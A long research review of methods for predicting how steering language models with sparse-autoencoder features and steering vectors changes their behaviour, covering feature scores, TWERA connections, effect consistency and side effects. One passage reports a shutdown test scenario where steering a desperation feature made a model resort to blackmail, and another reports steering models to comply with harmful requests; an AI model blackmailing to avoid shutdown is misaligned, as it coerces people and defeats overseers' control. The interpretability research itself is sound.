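A feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B that responds to the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Moderate steering had no clear effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 that promotes "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

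Arad and colleagues scored 100 features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Few had both a high input score and a high output score. Input features were common in the first half of the layers and output features in the last third, while features in the layers between mostly scored low on both. Depth alone is therefore a rough guide to which features will steer. The output score still helped within the later layers, where discarding features with low output scores raised the average number of listed tokens per generated text from about 0.8 to between 1.1 and 1.4.

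That test is partly circular, because the output score and the measure of success count the same tokens. AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods, is a more independent test. A language model grades each steered answer on whether it contains the intended concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently, and the three grades combine into a score from 0 to 2. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average in Gemma-2-9B from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. These scores are 1.9 and 1.2 times those from Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered run. The two- to threefold improvement they describe is relative to the lower scores that the AxBench paper had reported for SAEs. Asking for the concept in the prompt instead of steering scored about 1.07.

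Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, confirmed the benefit of selecting features by output score, using 90 SAEs they trained on three models. In Gemma-2-2B, this selection raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.233. Their own criterion, which measures how much amplifying a feature changes the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens, raised the average to 0.328. That figure is somewhat inflated because they tried steering with several groups of features and kept the best group for each SAE.

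How easily an SAE's features could be described was only weakly related to how well it steered. To measure this, a language model wrote a description of each feature from examples of text that activated it, then used the description to predict which other texts would activate it. In about 65% of pairs of SAEs, the one with the more accurate predictions also steered better, where chance is 50%. Prediction accuracy had almost no relation to how much an SAE gained from selecting better features.

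Both successful criteria require steering the feature, so they test its effect on a small scale rather than predict it from observation. They are still useful because a single steered pass takes far less computation than generating answers to many prompts. Among the statistics that need no steering, those describing what activates a feature were of little use for finding features that steer well.

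### Reliable detectors that control nothing

A feature can track a condition almost perfectly and still have no influence over the behaviour that should depend on it. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-2-2B about 50 invented entities, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two groups perfectly. One SAE feature was active on 88% of the invented entities and on none of the real ones. Yet multiplying its activation by as much as 50 did not make the model decline to answer more often. Adding the average difference between activations on invented and real entities made the model decline less often and make up more answers.

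One direction both detected and controlled another behaviour, whether the model wraps JSON, a data format, in code fences. Galeone and colleagues built it from the output weights of the two competing first tokens, an opening brace and a fence. The direction was excellent at distinguishing the two kinds of answer, and adding it removed the fences every time, which none of 100 random directions did. But it was nearly perpendicular to a direction computed from activations with and without fences, so recorded activations would not have led them to it. They also found that the angle between a detecting direction and a controlling one doesn't predict how steerable a behaviour is.

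An informal experiment posted on a forum shows how a correlation can be high for a trivial reason. The experimenter fine-tuned a small Gemma 4 model to adopt a personality specified by numbers in the prompt, such as 0.94 for neuroticism. Some features correlated with the number at around 0.9, but steering them hardly changed the model's personality, whereas steering with a contrastive activation addition vector did. The features probably responded only to the digits. In a set of 90 answers, the neuroticism the model expressed was also uncorrelated with the number in the prompt (−0.015), so a feature that tracked the number had little behaviour to control. For refusal, the features that detected harmful prompts overlapped considerably with those that made up an effective steering direction.

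*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) warns that a feature that seems to track reasoning may respond only to a cue word that often accompanies reasoning. Steering the feature makes the model produce that word more often, which can look like more reflective thinking.

In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla broke down steering vectors for 950 concepts into SAE features. If the vectors worked by activating the features that represent those concepts, those features should be prominent in the breakdown. But the matching feature was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, which is not significantly better than chance.

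### Labels that hold at only one strength

Researchers often check a feature's label by steering the feature once, at a typical strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that a single test is not enough. They propose a grid of tests that varies the strength and compares steering one feature with steering several at once and with steering in random directions.

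Their main example is a feature of the small model Qwen3-1.7B that is most active when the model denies having thoughts or emotions. They labelled it "AI self-disclaimer" based on those contexts. If the label described the feature's effect, adding the feature should produce more disclaimers and subtracting it should produce fewer. They asked the model questions about its own nature, such as whether it is sentient, and counted the disclaimers. The coefficients below are lengths in the residual stream, where the average vector had a length of about 1,577.

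| Coefficient | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Steering in either direction reduced disclaimers. At +500, the model often adopted a contemplative voice, describing itself as "deep in contemplation and introspection". But only 12 of 96 answers at that strength passed a check for repetitive phrasing and limited vocabulary, compared with 89 of 96 without steering.

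The same effect was cleaner in Gemma-2-2B. Subtracting a feature with a similar label reduced the share of answers with disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1%, as expected from the label. It also raised the share of answers written as "we" from 5.6% to 100%, which the label gave no reason to expect. The vocabulary was as varied as in unsteered answers.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that a label taken from top contexts describes when a feature is active, not what it causes. But they have little evidence that such switches are common. They screened 50 Qwen features and found no other coherent switch, possibly because the strengths needed to change the model's style had already degraded the text.

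Testing features one at a time also failed to predict what happened when they were combined. The researchers chose three Qwen features related to philosophy of mind, disclaimers and wonder. At a coefficient of −500, suppressing any one of them left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. Suppressing all three replaced the content with meaningless codes in 7 of 72 answers. The combined push was about twice as long as each separate one, so some extra damage was to be expected. But random pushes that distorted the stream by the same amount produced such codes in only 6 of 2,400 answers, and five other sets of three features produced none in 360 answers.

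### Selecting features by their correlation with success

Correlation does better when researchers use it to find candidates and then test them by steering. Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2025), in *CorrSteer*, correlate features with whether the model succeeds at a task, instead of with a topic. They have the model answer a few thousand questions and record each feature's highest activation while it writes the answer. For feature i, they compute the Pearson correlation

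rᵢ = Cov(zᵢ, y) / √(Var(zᵢ) × Var(y))

where zᵢ is that activation and y is the score for the answer, for instance 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. They set the steering strength to the feature's average activation on successful answers, so the push is usually of a natural size.

One version of the method steers with the feature with the highest correlation. Another takes the most correlated feature from each layer, which in Gemma-2-2B reduces about 400,000 features to 25. A pruned version then tests these features by steering and keeps only those that improve the model's performance on a separate set of validation questions. The conference abstract for *CorrSteer* calls correlation a "selection heuristic" and intervention "the causal test".

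The percentages below are for Gemma-2-2B. Higher is better on every benchmark.

| Benchmark | Unsteered | Single feature | One per layer | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 52.2 | 53.0 | 55.5 | 54.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder questions) | 30.4 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.6 |
| BBQ (social bias, ambiguous questions) | 59.5 | 62.4 | 62.1 | 66.0 |
| HarmBench (refusing harmful requests) | 46.6 | 46.6 | 73.8 | 66.1 |
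| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 54.4 | 53.6 | 40.3 | 53.1 |

On three further benchmarks, the gains were about one percentage point or less. The larger improvements came mostly from simple changes in behaviour. Without steering, Gemma sometimes answered multiple-choice questions with something other than one of the options, and steering largely stopped this. Cho and colleagues also say that the HarmBench gain mainly reflects more refusals rather than better detection of harmful requests.

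Correlation can be an unselective guide. On HarmBench, the chosen features include one labelled as responding to semicolons, with a correlation of 0.69, and one for food and culinary experiences, at 0.75. A feature labelled as responding to refusals had a correlation of 0.71. A refusal differs from a compliant answer in almost every word, so many features will correlate with it. A feature may also correlate with refusal because refusing activated it, since later activations respond to the model's earlier words that it can't help.

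Pruning is meant to remove such features, but it didn't always help. On GSM8K, it undid most of the damage from steering with one feature per layer, though the score remained slightly below the unsteered one. In Llama-3.1-8B, the pruned version matched or beat the unpruned one on six of seven benchmarks, and raised MMLU-Pro from 32.1% to 35.1%. But in Gemma, pruning worsened the results on MMLU and HarmBench, perhaps because some of the discarded features helped only in combination with others. The HarmBench validation set was also tiny, with about 12 prompts by the split Cho and colleagues describe, so the pruning decisions there must have been very noisy.

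None of the reported comparisons uses random features at matching strengths, which would have shown how much the choice of features matters. The closest test used negatively correlated features, one per layer. These lowered MMLU to 49.5% and cut accuracy on unambiguous BBQ questions from 75.4% to 12.2%, so not every set of features produces the gains.

Cho and colleagues measure side effects as the share of changed answers that changed for the worse. They report 0.20 on MMLU for one feature per layer, compared with 0.41 for fine-tuning. But the counts printed beside the 0.20 are 264 answers made worse and 299 improved, which would give 0.47. The same counts appear in the results for Llama, so they may be in the wrong table. The measure also misses any side effects outside the benchmark that the features were selected for.

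Cho and colleagues acknowledge the limitation that a single fixed set of features can't suit every prompt. *DSPA* (2026) instead uses examples of preferred and rejected responses to build a map from features active in a prompt to features that distinguish the preferred response. It then steers the model on each new prompt with the features that the map associates with that prompt.

### Weighting connections by co-activation

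Another approach is to look at what a feature is connected to. In a cross-layer transcoder, feature i connects to a later feature j through the *virtual weight* Vᵢⱼ, which is the same in every context.

Virtual weights alone can be misleading because millions of features share one stream. Nearly every pair has some connection, and it can be large even if the two features never activate together in ordinary text. The Anthropic researchers who introduced TWERA call this *interference*. When they listed the largest virtual weights of a feature that leads a model to name a game, many of the connected features had no apparent relation to games. TWERA reduces the problem by multiplying each weight by a measure of co-activation:

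TWERAᵢⱼ = Vᵢⱼ × E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

As described earlier, the fraction is the average activation of i, weighted by that of j.

As an invented example, suppose that a text has only four tokens, on which feature i has activations 4, 2, 0 and 0. It has connections to three later features:

| Later feature | Its activations | Virtual weight | E[aᵢaⱼ]/E[aⱼ] | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
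| Q | 0, 1, 3, 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| R | 0, 0, 0, 5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

For P, the average of the products is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1)/4 = 3.5 and the average activation is (3 + 1)/4 = 1, so the fraction is 3.5. R has the largest virtual weight, but its TWERA is zero because it is never active together with i. P has the highest TWERA even though its virtual weight is the smallest.

Including the weights also avoids the error that comes from relying on correlation alone. In the earlier linear example, regression attributed to feature A an effect on U that came from the correlated feature B. The virtual weight from A to U would be zero, so the TWERA would be zero too, however often A and U were active together.

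TWERA has weaknesses that matter for steering. It counts only direct connections through the residual stream and omits those that pass through attention or other features. Some extremely small weights get high TWERA values, so co-activation does more than filter out interference. TWERA also handles inhibition poorly. If one feature reliably keeps another inactive, the two are never active together and their TWERA is zero, even though suppressing the first might well let the second activate.

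Co-activation is a sensible guide to which connections matter when steering by scaling, because scaling works only where the feature is already active. But adding the feature's direction in an unusual context could activate R in the example, and TWERA ignores R completely.

### Telling look-alike features apart

Goel and colleagues used TWERA to explain why only one of the two "green" features changed the model's answer about the colour of grass. The feature that did not change the answer connects mainly to features for hexadecimal colour codes, such as those that predict the next digits of a code. The one that changed it connects to features for naming colours in various languages and in code, including one that makes the model say "green".

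If the ineffective feature represents green as a number, as this explanation holds, suppressing it should matter when the answer is a number. When the model was asked for the hex value of green, suppressing the feature changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). So the feature did have an effect, but it didn't show up in the answer to the question about grass.

A similar pattern appeared when the model was asked for the colour of a sapphire. Three features all seemed related to blue. One connected to general colour features, another to features for red, green and blue as a group, and the third to features for naming the colour blue. Only suppressing the third changed the answer, from "blue" to "red".

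To test the idea more systematically, they assembled 10 groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, suppressing exactly one of the features changed the model's answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic language model, to rank the features in each group from most to least likely to be that one. Opus ranked each group several times with the features in different orders, so that their positions in the list would not bias the result. The score for each ranking is the normalised rank of the correct feature:

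(rank − 1) / (number of features − 1)

The score is 0 if Opus ranks the correct feature first and 1 if Opus ranks it last. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, whatever the group size. With four features, for example, the possible scores are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Text that most activates it | 0.457 |
| The same, plus the output tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
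| Activating text, plus downstream features ranked by TWERA | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With activating text alone, Opus did barely better than guessing, and the list of promoted tokens added almost nothing. Downstream features helped more, but Opus was still often wrong even with all the information. In a group of four, 0.457 corresponds to an average place of about 2.4 and 0.355 to about 2.1, compared with 2.5 for guessing.

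Goel and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as preliminary. They tested only ten groups and give no error bars. If Opus ranked each group in much the same way every time, guessing would typically produce an average about 0.12 away from 0.5, so even 0.355 would not be clearly better than chance. Comparisons between the four rows are more reliable because they all use the same groups. The test is also deliberately hard on the standard descriptions, activating text and promoted tokens, because the features in each group were chosen to look alike. Poor scores for these descriptions therefore don't show that they are useless for features in general.

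The test doesn't compare TWERA with virtual weights alone or co-activation alone, so we can't tell whether co-activation contributed to the improvement or whether any reasonable list of downstream features would have helped as much. The results are consistent with co-activation being useful for deciding which known connections matter in ordinary text, a more modest role than predicting the effects of steering by itself. TWERA is also an average over all text, so it can't reflect how a feature's effect varies with context. Opus had to combine the list of connections with the prompt to work out which feature mattered in that context.

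The researchers also tested the method on desperation features, using a scenario in which a model learns that it will be shut down and can blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Several features seemed equally relevant, but most connected to features for discussing desperation, and only one connected to features for acting on it. Adding that feature made the model resort to blackmail, while adding any of the others did not. This is a single case, but it matters for deciding which features to monitor.

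The paper that introduced TWERA gives better evidence for using connections. For individual prompts, it estimates how much each feature influences later ones by adding up all the chains of connections between them, using the activations on that prompt instead of averages over text. In tests that removed features, the estimated influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effects on later features. It also predicted the effects on the model's output significantly better than direct connections alone or the strength of the feature's activation.

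## How consistent a feature's measured effects are

Most forecasts of steering described so far give one prediction per feature, such as a rank, a label or a list of connections. If a feature does different things in different contexts, no such prediction can be accurate, whatever data it comes from.

Suppose that removing a feature raises the logit of a word by 3 in half its contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half. The best single forecast is the average, a rise of 1. It is wrong by 2 every time, which gives a squared error of 4. Forecasting no change gives an average squared error of (9 + 1)/2 = 5. Knowing the average effect exactly therefore removes only a fifth of the error. Someone who also knew which half each context belonged to could remove all of it.

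The same limit applies to whole vectors of logit changes. If the effects all have length 1, the best single forecast is their average. It accounts for a fraction R² of their squared length, where R is the length of the average and also Duan's stability score. With a stability of 0.2, one vector can account for at most 4% of the effects' squared length. The groups of features that Duan steered in Gemma and Llama had an average stability of about 0.2, even with the signs of the cosines ignored.

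This limit applies to decoder geometry, co-activation counts and average connections because they are the same in every context, but it doesn't apply to a Jacobian computed separately for each context.

### Removing one feature in many contexts

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, by Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, measures this variation for features from three SAEs. Each SAE has about 65,000 features and is applied to the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, near the middle of the model. The SAEs differ in how they limit feature activity. The ReLU SAE penalises it, while the TopK SAE keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features. The Matryoshka Batch TopK SAE applies such a limit across a batch of tokens and also trains smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one.

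Their method, *Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis*, takes up to 64 contexts in which a feature is active, removes the feature in each, and records the change in the logits:

Δ = logits(x̂ − ad) − logits(x̂)

Here x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of the activation vector, a is the feature's activation and d is its decoder direction. With x̂ as the baseline, both runs miss the same part of the original vector, so the error cancels. Comparing the run without the feature to an ordinary run of the model would mix the effect of removing the feature with the effect of the part that x̂ always misses.

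The drawback is that the model's later layers receive a reconstruction instead of the original vector in both runs, and a feature's effect depends on the rest of the stream. Subtracting ad from the original vector would also isolate the feature, and it is what someone steering the model would do. The measured effects might differ somewhat under that intervention.

The immediate change, −ad, points the same way in every context, so any variation in the direction of Δ comes from the later layers. To describe that variation, the method scales every Δ to length 1 and sorts each feature's cloud of effects into the first class whose tests it passes:

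| Class | Shape of the cloud | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| Directed ray | One direction | Average cosine between pairs of effects is at least 0.8 |
| Axis | One line, with effects pointing both ways along it | One dimension holds 80% of the squared length, with at least 15% of contexts on each side |
| Mixture | Two to four distinct directions | Average cosine within each group is at least 0.7 |
| Low-dimensional | A few dimensions, or an average direction plus deviations in a few dimensions | Up to eight dimensions hold 90% of the squared length, or up to four hold 80% of the deviations |
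| Diffuse | Many dimensions | No earlier class fits, and the spread is demonstrably wide |
| Undefined | Unclear | No class fits |

Features with fewer than eight usable contexts get no class.

### Facts and operations

Hoang and colleagues expected the consistency of a feature's effects to depend on what the feature does. They call a feature *value-like* if it is tied to a fixed piece of information, such as the country a city is in, and *pointer-like* if it supports an operation on whatever the prompt contains, such as copying the word that followed an earlier phrase.

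To select value-like features, they used a benchmark that swaps features between prompts about two cities, and kept those needed to make the model name the other city's country. For pointer-like features, they selected those active in at least 90% of a task's examples. The four tasks were copying, labelling by trigger words, applying invented rules, and translating single words. These features affect the model's output. Removing the nine TopK features selected for the labelling task cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, whereas removing nine similarly active features left it at 93.6% on average.

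| | Value-like, ReLU | Value-like, TopK | Value-like, Matryoshka | Pointer-like, all three SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features tested | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 | 239 |
| Directed ray | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Axis or mixture | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Low-dimensional | 14.0% | 36.3% | 30.3% | 1.3% |
| Diffuse | 24.1% | 23.7% | 25.8% | 31.0% |
| Undefined | 61.7% | 37.8% | 43.4% | 66.5% |

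Only 25 of the 10,632 value-like features and three of the pointer-like ones pushed the logits in a consistent direction. The inconsistency is easy to understand for pointer-like features, because copying "apple" and copying "car" may use the same feature but have to raise different logits.

However, the test for a directed ray is strict. A feature whose effects have an average cosine of 0.6 fails it, even though a single vector could account for about 60% of the squared length of those effects. The counts show that near-perfect consistency is rare, but not how many features are consistent enough for a rough prediction.

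The contrast between value-like and pointer-like features is less well supported. Eight vectors can't span more than eight dimensions, so a feature with exactly eight contexts counts as low-dimensional under the published thresholds even if its effects are unrelated. Value-like features often have few contexts, and between 40% and 59% of those selected were dropped for having fewer than eight. Pointer-like features are active almost everywhere in their tasks, so they rarely pass for this reason. The paper marks most results from fewer than 32 contexts as exploratory and warns against extending its conclusions to the many undefined features. It also covers only one layer of one small model.

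### Steering vectors that push the wrong way

Researchers had already found inconsistent effects when steering whole behaviours. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, used contrastive activation addition on 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions. For each question, they measured how the difference in logits between the answer that matched the behaviour and the other answer changed as they increased the steering strength. On several datasets, steering lowered the matching answer's logit relative to the other's for almost half the questions.

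Some of the variation between questions had a trivial cause. The vectors worked better when the matching answer was labelled with one letter, "A" or "B" depending on the dataset, even though the letters were assigned at random. A similar bias affected "Yes" and "No". These biases explained much of the variation on some datasets and little on others.

The averages were far more consistent. Datasets' steerability in Llama-2-7B had a rank correlation of 0.77 with their steerability in Qwen-1.5-14B, a larger model from another developer. Within Llama, the correlation between steerability on ordinary prompts and on prompts with added instructions was 0.89. It is therefore possible to forecast quite well which behaviours will respond to steering on average, but not how steering will affect the answer to a given question.

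In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of this unreliability in the activations used to build the vectors. They tested 36 of these behaviours in Llama-2-7B. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

Two properties of the training activations predicted which behaviours would steer reliably. Each training question yields a difference between the activations for its two answers, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. The first property, directional agreement, is the average cosine between the individual differences and the vector. The second is how well the two sets of activations separate along the vector:

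d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²)/2)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average positions of the two sets along the vector and σ₊ and σ₋ are their standard deviations. If the averages are 2 apart, d′ is 4 when both standard deviations are 0.5, and 1 when both are 2. Behaviours with higher agreement or higher d′ had larger steering effects and fewer reversals. Both properties come from runs without steering, so this is a real success for observed activations.

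Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, also measured how much the individual differences cancel when they are averaged into a steering vector. The differences were typically about twice as long as the vector for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable. Because the differences vary little in length, the vector accounts for about 25% of their squared length for the most steerable behaviours and about 6% or less for the least steerable. A single direction is therefore a crude summary of what separates the two answers, even for the most steerable behaviours.

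Adding instructions or worked examples to the training prompts made the differences agree much more closely, but the resulting vectors steered no more reliably. Across seven kinds of training prompt, the vectors still moved between 29% and 43% of questions the wrong way. Agreement therefore seems to result from the model representing a behaviour simply, though Braun acknowledges that the evidence for this is only correlational.

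Later work extends these results beyond one model. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that separability still predicts steering success across model families after controlling for major confounders.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports results for a measure called linear accessibility, which reflects how a concept is organised in the model's output space. In five models, the measure's rank correlation with the largest effect of steering was between 0.86 and 0.91, much higher than Duan's correlations for single SAE features. Some concepts were present in the activations but not aligned with the output, and steering them had no effect. The measure predicts how concepts rank by peak effect, but not what steering will do on a particular prompt.

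### How the response grows with the push

A feature's effect can also be out of proportion to the size of the push. Apollo Research described *activation plateaus*, in which small pushes barely change a model's output and larger ones change it sharply.

An informal experiment posted on a forum in 2026 compared the plateaus for different kinds of direction in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B. The experimenters built contrastive directions from matched prompts, such as the same sentences in English and Mandarin. They rotated activations at an early layer towards each direction, keeping the activations' length fixed, and measured how far the activations at the second-to-last layer moved. Activations left the plateau after much smaller rotations towards contrastive directions than towards the others. Most SAE directions behaved like random ones, even when the experimenters chose features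 that were strongly active on the prompt.

A plateau makes linear forecasts inaccurate because the derivative at zero push describes only the plateau. Suppose the response grows by 0.1 per unit of push up to 5 units and by 2 per unit after that. The derivative forecasts a response of 1 to a push of 10 units, but the true response is 0.5 + 10 = 10.5. Measurements at low strength have the same weakness, so Duan's rankings, which come from pushes that barely alter the output, may not hold at strengths that change what a model writes.

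*Evidence for feature specific error correction in LLMs* found in six models that contrastive directions produce a stronger response than mixtures of them. In a linear system, if two directions had equal and unrelated effects, a mixture of the same length would produce as large a response as either direction alone. Adding separately measured effects may therefore poorly predict the effect of a combined push that stays on the plateau.

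Contrastive directions may do better because they move a feature together with the features that usually activate with it, so the result looks more like an ordinary activation. The poor results for SAE directions may also depend on the SAE. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* found that directions from sparser SAEs had more influence on the output. The forum experiment pushed mainly at very early layers, and the plateaus were weaker at layer 8.

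### Steering one behaviour and moving others

Inconsistency also affects side effects. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, used five steering methods to make three models comply with harmful requests, hallucinate less or show less bias. They then scored the models on 17 datasets covering seven areas of behaviour. Their measure of side effects, *entanglement*, is

√(average over the other datasets of (score with steering − score without)²)

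If four scores change by 10, −10, 0 and 0 points, the entanglement is 7.1. Improvements count as much as harms.

Whichever behaviour the researchers steered, social behaviours (such as flattering the user) and normative judgement (which covers morality and politics) changed most. The highest average entanglement for any area was above 10% in Llama-3.1-8B and around 5% in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The average for reasoning stayed below 2%. Individual results could be much worse than these averages, with some social behaviours degrading by as much as 76%.

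The direction of a side effect was harder to predict than which behaviors were likely to be affected. Steering against answers that contradict the supplied text made Gemma's political answers more left-leaning and Llama's more right-leaning. Making Llama comply with harmful requests severely worsened its scores for explicit bias and morality, while the same change in Qwen affected them negligibly. The direction also depended on the steering method. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama against unsupported factual claims, one method also reduced contradictions of the supplied text and another increased them.

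*Conditional steering*, which applies the vector only to prompts that resemble the intended target, had some success. For harmful requests, it worked as well as unrestricted steering in all three models and caused less entanglement. It did poorly for bias, probably because the bias questions resembled the ordinary instructions used to set the threshold, so the vector was applied too often. Even a crude test of context can therefore remove some side effects if the contexts are easy to tell apart.

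An average score can hide this kind of inconsistency. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* reports that steering against social stereotypes suppressed stereotyped outputs in pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned models. Aggregate metrics concealed the problem in the fine-tuned models.

### Unpredictable, or predictable from the context

The same push in the same context still changes the logits in the same way every time, apart from small numerical differences. It remains uncertain whether a forecast that is given the context could predict this change using less compute than a steered run.

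In some cases, a feature's effects vary with the prompt according to simple rules, and a forecast that ignores the prompt fails. The effect of a copying feature should depend on which word the model is about to copy. On some of Tan and colleagues' datasets, which letter stood for the matching answer explained much of the variation. One of the "green" features mattered for the hex code but not for the colour's name.

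For most features, nobody knows whether such a rule exists. Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis describes the shape of a feature's cloud of effects but doesn't try to predict where a new context will fall in it. A diffuse cloud could mean that the effect depends on the prompt in an orderly way, or in a way too complicated to be useful. Comparing how well a feature's average effect and the derivative in each new context predict the measured effect would help to separate these possibilities. If the derivative did much better, the average would be failing because it ignores context. If both did badly, the push might be too large, and repeating the test with a smaller coefficient would show whether it was.

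Low-dimensional clouds are the most promising for finding such rules, because a forecast would need only a few numbers for each context. A diffuse effect could require a separate forecast for each of Gemma's roughly 256,000 logits.

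## Predictors trained on earlier interventions

When weights and ordinary text leave the effects of steering uncertain, researchers can steer many times, record the results and fit a predictor to them. Duan did this on a small scale, using 240 steered examples to train a regression that predicts one number per feature. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024) presents a much more ambitious method, SAE-Targeted Steering, which predicts the change in every feature of an SAE for any vector added to the residual stream.

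### A map from vectors to effects

They worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B and an SAE with 16,384 features at layer 12. To measure what a vector does, they add it at that layer while the model writes short texts, and have the unsteered model write others. They then feed both sets of texts back through the model as far as layer 12 and record the SAE's feature activations. The effect of the vector is a list of 16,384 differences:

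y = (average activations on steered text) − (average activations on unsteered text)

Duan compared activations with and without steering on the same text. Here a feature changes only if the model writes different words. For example, steering with a feature that is active on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", raised features for the digits of years, because the model began writing years. Another feature responds to the word "say", and steering with it raised a feature for "hello". A table of features active on the same token could easily miss such links, though a table of which features tend to follow others might not.

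Chalnev and colleagues made this measurement for 50,000 vectors, which they took from the decoder of a larger SAE at the same layer. They set the strength separately for each vector, so that the model's loss (its average error in predicting text) always rose by 0.5. Then they fitted a linear map by minimising squared error:

ŷ = xM + b

Here x is the steering vector scaled to length 1, ŷ is the predicted effect on all the features, and M and b are the learned parameters. The linear gene model has the same form. It also learns a matrix from measured interventions and applies it to new ones, but it fits 100 numbers, while M has about 38 million.

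They use the map in reverse to design a steering vector for a chosen feature j:

s = Mⱼ/‖Mⱼ‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖

Mⱼ is the column of M for feature j. The first term is the vector of length 1 with the largest predicted effect on that feature. The second term counters the changes listed in b, which the map predicts for every vector.

This formula does not penalise side effects on other features, but Chalnev and colleagues think that their way of setting the strengths does so indirectly. Suppose two directions raise feature j equally per unit of length, but one is more disruptive and raises the loss by 0.5 at a length of 40, while the other does so only at 80. The more disruptive direction then has half the measured effect on j, because it is measured at half the length. Both vectors enter the regression with length 1, so the map favours the less disruptive one.

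### How well the map steers

Chalnev and colleagues test the steering vectors that the map produces. They don't report how accurately the map predicts the effects of vectors outside its training set, which would test the predictor directly. In their test, the model continued the words "I think" while they steered it towards one of nine topics, such as weddings or London. GPT-4o-mini rated each text for topic and coherence, and the score is the product of the two ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

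Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* and added their own method, FGAA. The table gives each method's average over the nine topics at its best strength.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B, Chalnev | Gemma-2-2B, Soo | Gemma-2-9B, Chalnev | Gemma-2-9B, Soo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder direction of the feature | 0.129 | 0.140 | 0.218 | 0.227 |
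| Contrastive activation addition | 0.217 | 0.220 | 0.253 | 0.273 |
| SAE-Targeted Steering | 0.360 | 0.365 | 0.338 | 0.347 |
| FGAA | not tested | 0.470 | not tested | 0.398 |

The methods in the first and third rows target the same features, so the difference between their scores comes from using the measured effects, which nearly tripled the score in the smaller model. The advantage over contrastive activation addition is less certain, because in the larger model that method did better on four of the nine topics and about equally well on a fifth. The two studies agree closely, but Soo and colleagues reused the published maps, so they did not test whether a newly trained map would work as well. Neither study compared steering with asking the model for the topic, which beat every steering method in *AxBench*.

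One result casts doubt on whether the map accurately predicts all of a vector's effects. If it did, one could solve it for the vector that raises feature j and disturbs the other features as little as possible. Chalnev and colleagues tried this with a pseudoinverse and got an average score of only 0.120, slightly worse than the plain decoder direction. This suggests that the map is more useful for finding a direction that produces a feature than for predicting that direction's other effects. It doesn't prove that the true relationship is nonlinear, because solving a fitted map in this way magnifies its errors wherever the data hardly constrain it.

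They also looked for a single rotation that would turn any decoder direction into a good steering vector. The rotation averaged 0.31 and beat the targeted method on four topics. It can be applied to features whose effects nobody has measured. Its success suggests that many features share part of the difference between the direction that represents them and the direction that makes the model write about them.

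FGAA targets several features at once. Soo and colleagues compare texts that do and don't show a behaviour, discard features that are active too often to be specific, and keep a few of those whose activity differs most between the two sets. The published map then converts this target into a vector. FGAA did best on eight of the nine topics in the smaller model. However, the researchers chose the number of features to keep separately for each of these nine topics, so some of the gain may come from that tuning.

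### Alternatives to a linear map

Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, designs vectors without steering the model first. The method records how often each feature fires on two bodies of text, one with the desired property and one without. It then estimates from the SAE's own weights how adding a vector v would change each firing rate:

change in pᵢ ≈ β pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(wᵢ · v)

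where pᵢ is the firing rate of feature i, wᵢ is its row of encoder weights and β is a constant. By this estimate, features that fire about half the time respond most, and features that almost never or almost always fire hardly respond. An algorithm picks features one at a time to bring the rates closer to those of the desired text.

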